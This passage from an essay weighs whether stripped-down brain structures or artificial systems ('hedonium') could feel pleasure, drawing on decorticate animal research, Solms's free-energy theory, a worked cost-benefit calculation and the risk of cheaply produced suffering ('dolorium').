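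The designer might also improve on evolution, which has favoured pleasure only where it helped animals survive and reproduce. An animal that stayed blissful after its first mouthful would stop eating and soon starve. Natural selection has never favoured animals for getting the most pleasure from each neuron, so it would be surprising if any living brain came close to that maximum.

The evidence from decorticate animals and children with hydranencephaly gives good reason to think that pleasure doesn't need most of what makes human minds impressive. It is much weaker evidence that a far smaller or simpler subcortex could still produce pleasure. No experimenter has removed an animal's needs, its body and its ability to choose between actions, and then found signs of pleasure in what was left. The subcortex's age doesn't show that it is simple, either. It may have changed little over hundreds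 of millions of years because it is intricate and most changes to it are fatal.

### Does pleasure need a body?

Decorticate rats that play have living bodies with needs, and those needs are central to the main brainstem theories. If pleasure is the feeling of having a need met, something without needs cannot feel pleasure.

Solms's theory also makes permanent bliss hard to achieve. In its computational form, a rise in precision, the system's confidence in a signal, feels good, and a fall feels bad. Under the earlier formula for one signal, *F* = ½(Π*e*² − ln Π), a system that lowers its free energy by adjusting precision changes it at the rate

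dΠ/d*t* = −η ∂*F*/∂Π = (η/2)(1/Π − *e*²)

where η is a positive number that sets the speed. Precision therefore rises as long as the squared error is smaller than 1/Π, the variance that the system expects.

Suppose precision starts at ¼ (an expected variance of 4) and the actual error is half a degree, so *e*² is 0.25. Precision rises more and more slowly until it levels off at 4, where the expected variance equals *e*². If the pleasure lies in this rise, it fades as the rise slows. Even with no error, the rise would keep slowing. To get another strong burst of pleasure, the system would first have to lose confidence, which should feel bad. On this simple version of the theory, hedonium would have to go through cycles of need and relief. Solms also thinks feeling appears only when several needs compete, so hedonium would need more than this one equation.

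A defender of hedonium can reply that the body could be simulated. People who have lost an arm sometimes feel pain in the missing arm, so the brain doesn't need the arm to produce that feeling. A designer might likewise supply signals of hunger and fullness without a stomach. Birch leaves open whether feeling requires a real body, a virtual one or none.

This is a good answer to anyone who insists that feeling requires a living body. But people with phantom pain still have the rest of a living body, so their case doesn't show that a brain could feel with only simulated signals. On this reply, the designer would also have to build a model of a body, its needs and whatever might satisfy them. That might still take few resources, but it is much more than a piece of reward circuitry.

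### Could a hotspot feel pleasure by itself?

The drugs that Murata and Berridge injected into the hedonic hotspots only strengthened a reaction that sugar had already started. This is not evidence that hedonium built from hotspots alone would feel pleasure.

The best argument for minimal structures starts from decerebrate rats. They accept sugar without a working connection to the forebrain hotspots, so the brainstem might contain the basic circuit for a liking reaction. A designer could try to copy that circuit and leave out the hotspots.

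A liking reaction is easy to copy without any feeling. Birch describes robotic patients at Imperial College London that make pained faces when a trainee doctor presses on them. The machine has to register pressure and map it to an expression, which is not enough for pain on any credible theory. A robot that licked its lips at sugar would be just as easy to build, and its reaction would be equally poor evidence of pleasure. We would need a reason to think that decerebrate rats feel anything before believing that a copy of their brainstem circuit does.

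Isolating the circuit would also remove most of the evidence of pleasure. We attribute pleasure to a rat because it plays, licks or seeks something out. A clump of tissue with no mouth or limbs can do none of these things, even if it feels something. Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini call a conscious system cut off in this way an "island of awareness". The smaller and more isolated the structure, the more we have to rely on conflicting theories.

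Researchers could reduce the gap gradually. Birch imagines connecting a mouse's living brainstem to an organoid, and thinks the result should count as a sentience candidate. If such a preparation could control its own stimulation, its choices would be some evidence of what it valued. They wouldn't establish that it enjoyed anything, since wanting alone could drive the same choices.

### From neurons to other materials

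Surgeons have removed parts of brains made of living cells, so their results can't show that a computer doing the same calculations would feel anything. Muehlhauser assumes functionalism, the view that the right processing would be enough for consciousness in any material. Anil Seth rejects that assumption in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

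The best-known reply is a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with devices that did exactly the same work. The person would go on praising chocolate as sincerely as before. It would be strange if the pleasure faded during the operation while the person, thinking clearly, kept insisting it was as strong as ever.

I find no comparable argument for hedonium, because it would be a stripped-down system.

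The argument concerns a complete working copy of a brain, so any support it gives to the idea of artificial pleasure doesn't extend to a copy missing most of its parts.

Even a complete copy of a tiny nervous system is hard to make. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since the 1980s. In 2014 a project called OpenWorm used that map to control a Lego robot, which backed away when something touched its front, roughly as a worm does. Birch reports that ten years later nobody had fully emulated the worm's behaviour. The map doesn't show how strong each connection is, how it changes with experience, or what happens inside each neuron. When the worm steers by smell, for example, it combines signals about head position and odour strength within a single neuron.

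Shortcuts could also remove something that feeling requires without changing behavior, as Muehlhauser illustrates with encryption. In the example, feeling requires one part of the brain to pass unencrypted information to a second part. Engineers rewire the brain so that the first part encrypts the information, the second works on it without decrypting it, and a third decrypts the result. The person behaves as before and still reports pleasure, but the step that feeling required no longer happens. Hedonium would consist largely of shortcuts, and because nobody knows whether feeling depends on a step like this, a designer can't tell which shortcuts are safe.

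Some theories that focus on the cortex make it seem easier for simple systems to have feelings than the brainstem theories do. Hakwan Lau thinks a perception becomes conscious when a second process in the brain classifies it as a reliable sign of the outside world. He accepts that, on his theory, very simple programs and robots may be conscious. Birch suggests that a version of the theory for pleasure would need one system that evaluates things as good or bad and another that checks those evaluations. Birch sees no major technical obstacle to building this, although Lau also requires a rational agent with beliefs, desires and plans.

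Someone defending the view that minimal structures can feel pleasure therefore doesn't have to rely on decorticate rats. But Birch admits that the result is very hard to believe and might be a reason to doubt the theories.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose someone could build a reduced system containing only the structures below the cortex. Let *k* be the factor by which this cuts the resources needed, *p* the chance that the system feels pleasure at all, and *r* the intensity of its pleasure relative to a whole brain's. The resources for one whole brain would pay for *k* reduced systems. Their expected pleasure, compared with that of the whole brain, is

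gain = *p* × *r* × *k*

A gain above 1 favours the reduced systems. With *p* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1, the result depends on what we count:

| What counts as a resource | *k* | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the whole brain, against those below the cortex without the cerebellum | 125 | 3.75 |
| Neurons, leaving the cerebellum out of both systems | 25 | 0.75 |
| Neurons, keeping the cerebellum in both systems | 1.2 | 0.04 |
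| Brain mass, against the mass below the cortex without the cerebellum | 12.5 | 0.38 |

The reduced system is worth building only if *p* × *r* is greater than 1/*k*. In the first two rows, *p* × *r* is 0.03. Because 1/*k* is 0.008 in the first row and 0.04 in the second, the system is worth building in the first row but not in the second.

The second row is the fairer comparison, since people born without a cerebellum still seem to have experiences. If pleasure doesn't need the cerebellum, a designer could leave it out and keep the cortex. In the first row, most of that saving is wrongly attributed to removing the cortex.

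None of the rows includes a body. A resting adult's brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. If both kinds of brain needed an ordinary human body, shrinking the brain would save less than a fifth of the total, *k* would be about 1.25, and the gain would be only 0.04. A small or simulated body could make the reduced system much more attractive. The dispute about bodies therefore affects how much energy the system needs as well as its chance of success.

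No experiment supports the assumed values of *p* and *r*. If *p* were 0.05, even the first row would give a gain of only about 0.6. If the reduced system's pleasure were as intense as a whole brain's, the second row would give 7.5. Making the system ten times smaller would increase the gain only if *p* × *r* fell by less than a factor of ten, and *p* might fall steeply if a designer removed parts that are essential according to the brainstem theories.

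An average also leaves out the risk, because copies of one design would probably all feel pleasure or all feel nothing. In the first row, there is a 30 percent chance of getting 12.5 times the pleasure of a whole brain and a 70 percent chance of getting none.

### Attempts to build feeling

Solms believes artificial consciousness is possible in principle, according to Closer to Truth. The blog review *Mark Solms’ theory of consciousness* (2021) reports that he thinks building it is the way to find out whether he has explained consciousness. His project at the University of Cape Town aims to create an agent with several needs, including rest. UCT Neuroscience Institute's *The matter of consciousness* explains that the agent must learn to meet these needs in a changing and increasingly complex environment, first by trial and error and later by imagining the results of different actions.

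His confidence depends on his view, expressed in the PRISM interview *Engineering Consciousness*, that the brainstem does more than power a conscious cortex. If it only supplied power, an artificial brainstem would not be conscious.

Even if an agent met all its needs, we would not know whether it felt anything. One possible test comes from animal research. Many scientists infer that an animal has feelings if it prefers places where it received a drug such as morphine, since the drug has no nutritional value that would explain the preference. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) considers this kind of evidence in a case study of an artificial agent.

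A place preference would be weaker evidence of pleasure in a machine than in a rat. Wanting could produce it without liking, and a programmer could produce it by storing a high value for one location. The evidence would be stronger if the agent developed the preference without anyone designing or training it to pass the test. Even then, we would need a reason to think that the process behind the preference was felt, and nobody has yet shown that an agent of this kind feels anything.

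Unlike with animals, researchers can inspect every part of an artificial agent and remove it cleanly. In *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*, Sanyal (2026) built three versions of an agent. The first has a basic control system, the second adds a loop that keeps a sensory signal going, and the third also has variables for valence and arousal. Sanyal used them to study a preference for sensory experience for its own sake, and doesn't claim that the agent is conscious. Comparing the versions can show which part causes a behaviour, much as surgery does in a rat, but it can't show that a variable called "valence" feels good. Muehlhauser discusses an even simpler program that only increases a number called "my_pain".

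Damasio is more doubtful that feeling could exist in software alone. Birch places him between those who think mammals need a cortex to feel and those who think a midbrain is enough, because he emphasises both regions. In 2019 Damasio and Kingson Man proposed robots made of soft materials that could be damaged and that would have to regulate their own condition. Like a living body, such a machine would have something at stake. Man and Damasio wrote of "equivalents" of feeling, which is more cautious than claiming that the robots would feel. If feeling requires a vulnerable body, artificial pleasure might still be possible, but each unit would need sensors, repairs and protection, so it would be far from a uniform block of material that feels pleasure.

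### Cheap suffering

Shulman also named the painful counterpart of hedonium "dolorium". Every step of the argument that minimal structures could feel pleasure using few resources applies equally to dolorium, including the formula for the gain. If feeling doesn't need a cortex, suffering doesn't need language or self-reflection either.

The evidence for suffering without a cortex may be stronger than the evidence for pleasure. Coppola found that animals decorticated as adults mostly lose their expressions of joy but keep those of fear and anger. The loss of joyful expressions may have other explanations, but the pattern gives no reason to expect a minimal brain to be happy.

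Trying to build pleasure could also accidentally produce suffering. In rats, a drug that increases liking reactions at one spot in the brain can reduce them a short distance away, and losing the ventral pallidum turns liking for sugar into disgust. If such reactions are felt, a small design error could turn a pleasant experience into an unpleasant one. An error that left only wanting might create something that constantly craved things without enjoying them.

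Small systems would be easy to make in large numbers, and few people would notice if they suffered. Birch worries that researchers might experiment without limit on emulated insects, fish or mice, which could never pass a language test. He proposes licensing companies whose work carries even a small risk of producing artificial sentience candidates, with a code of practice that requires them to be open about what they are building.
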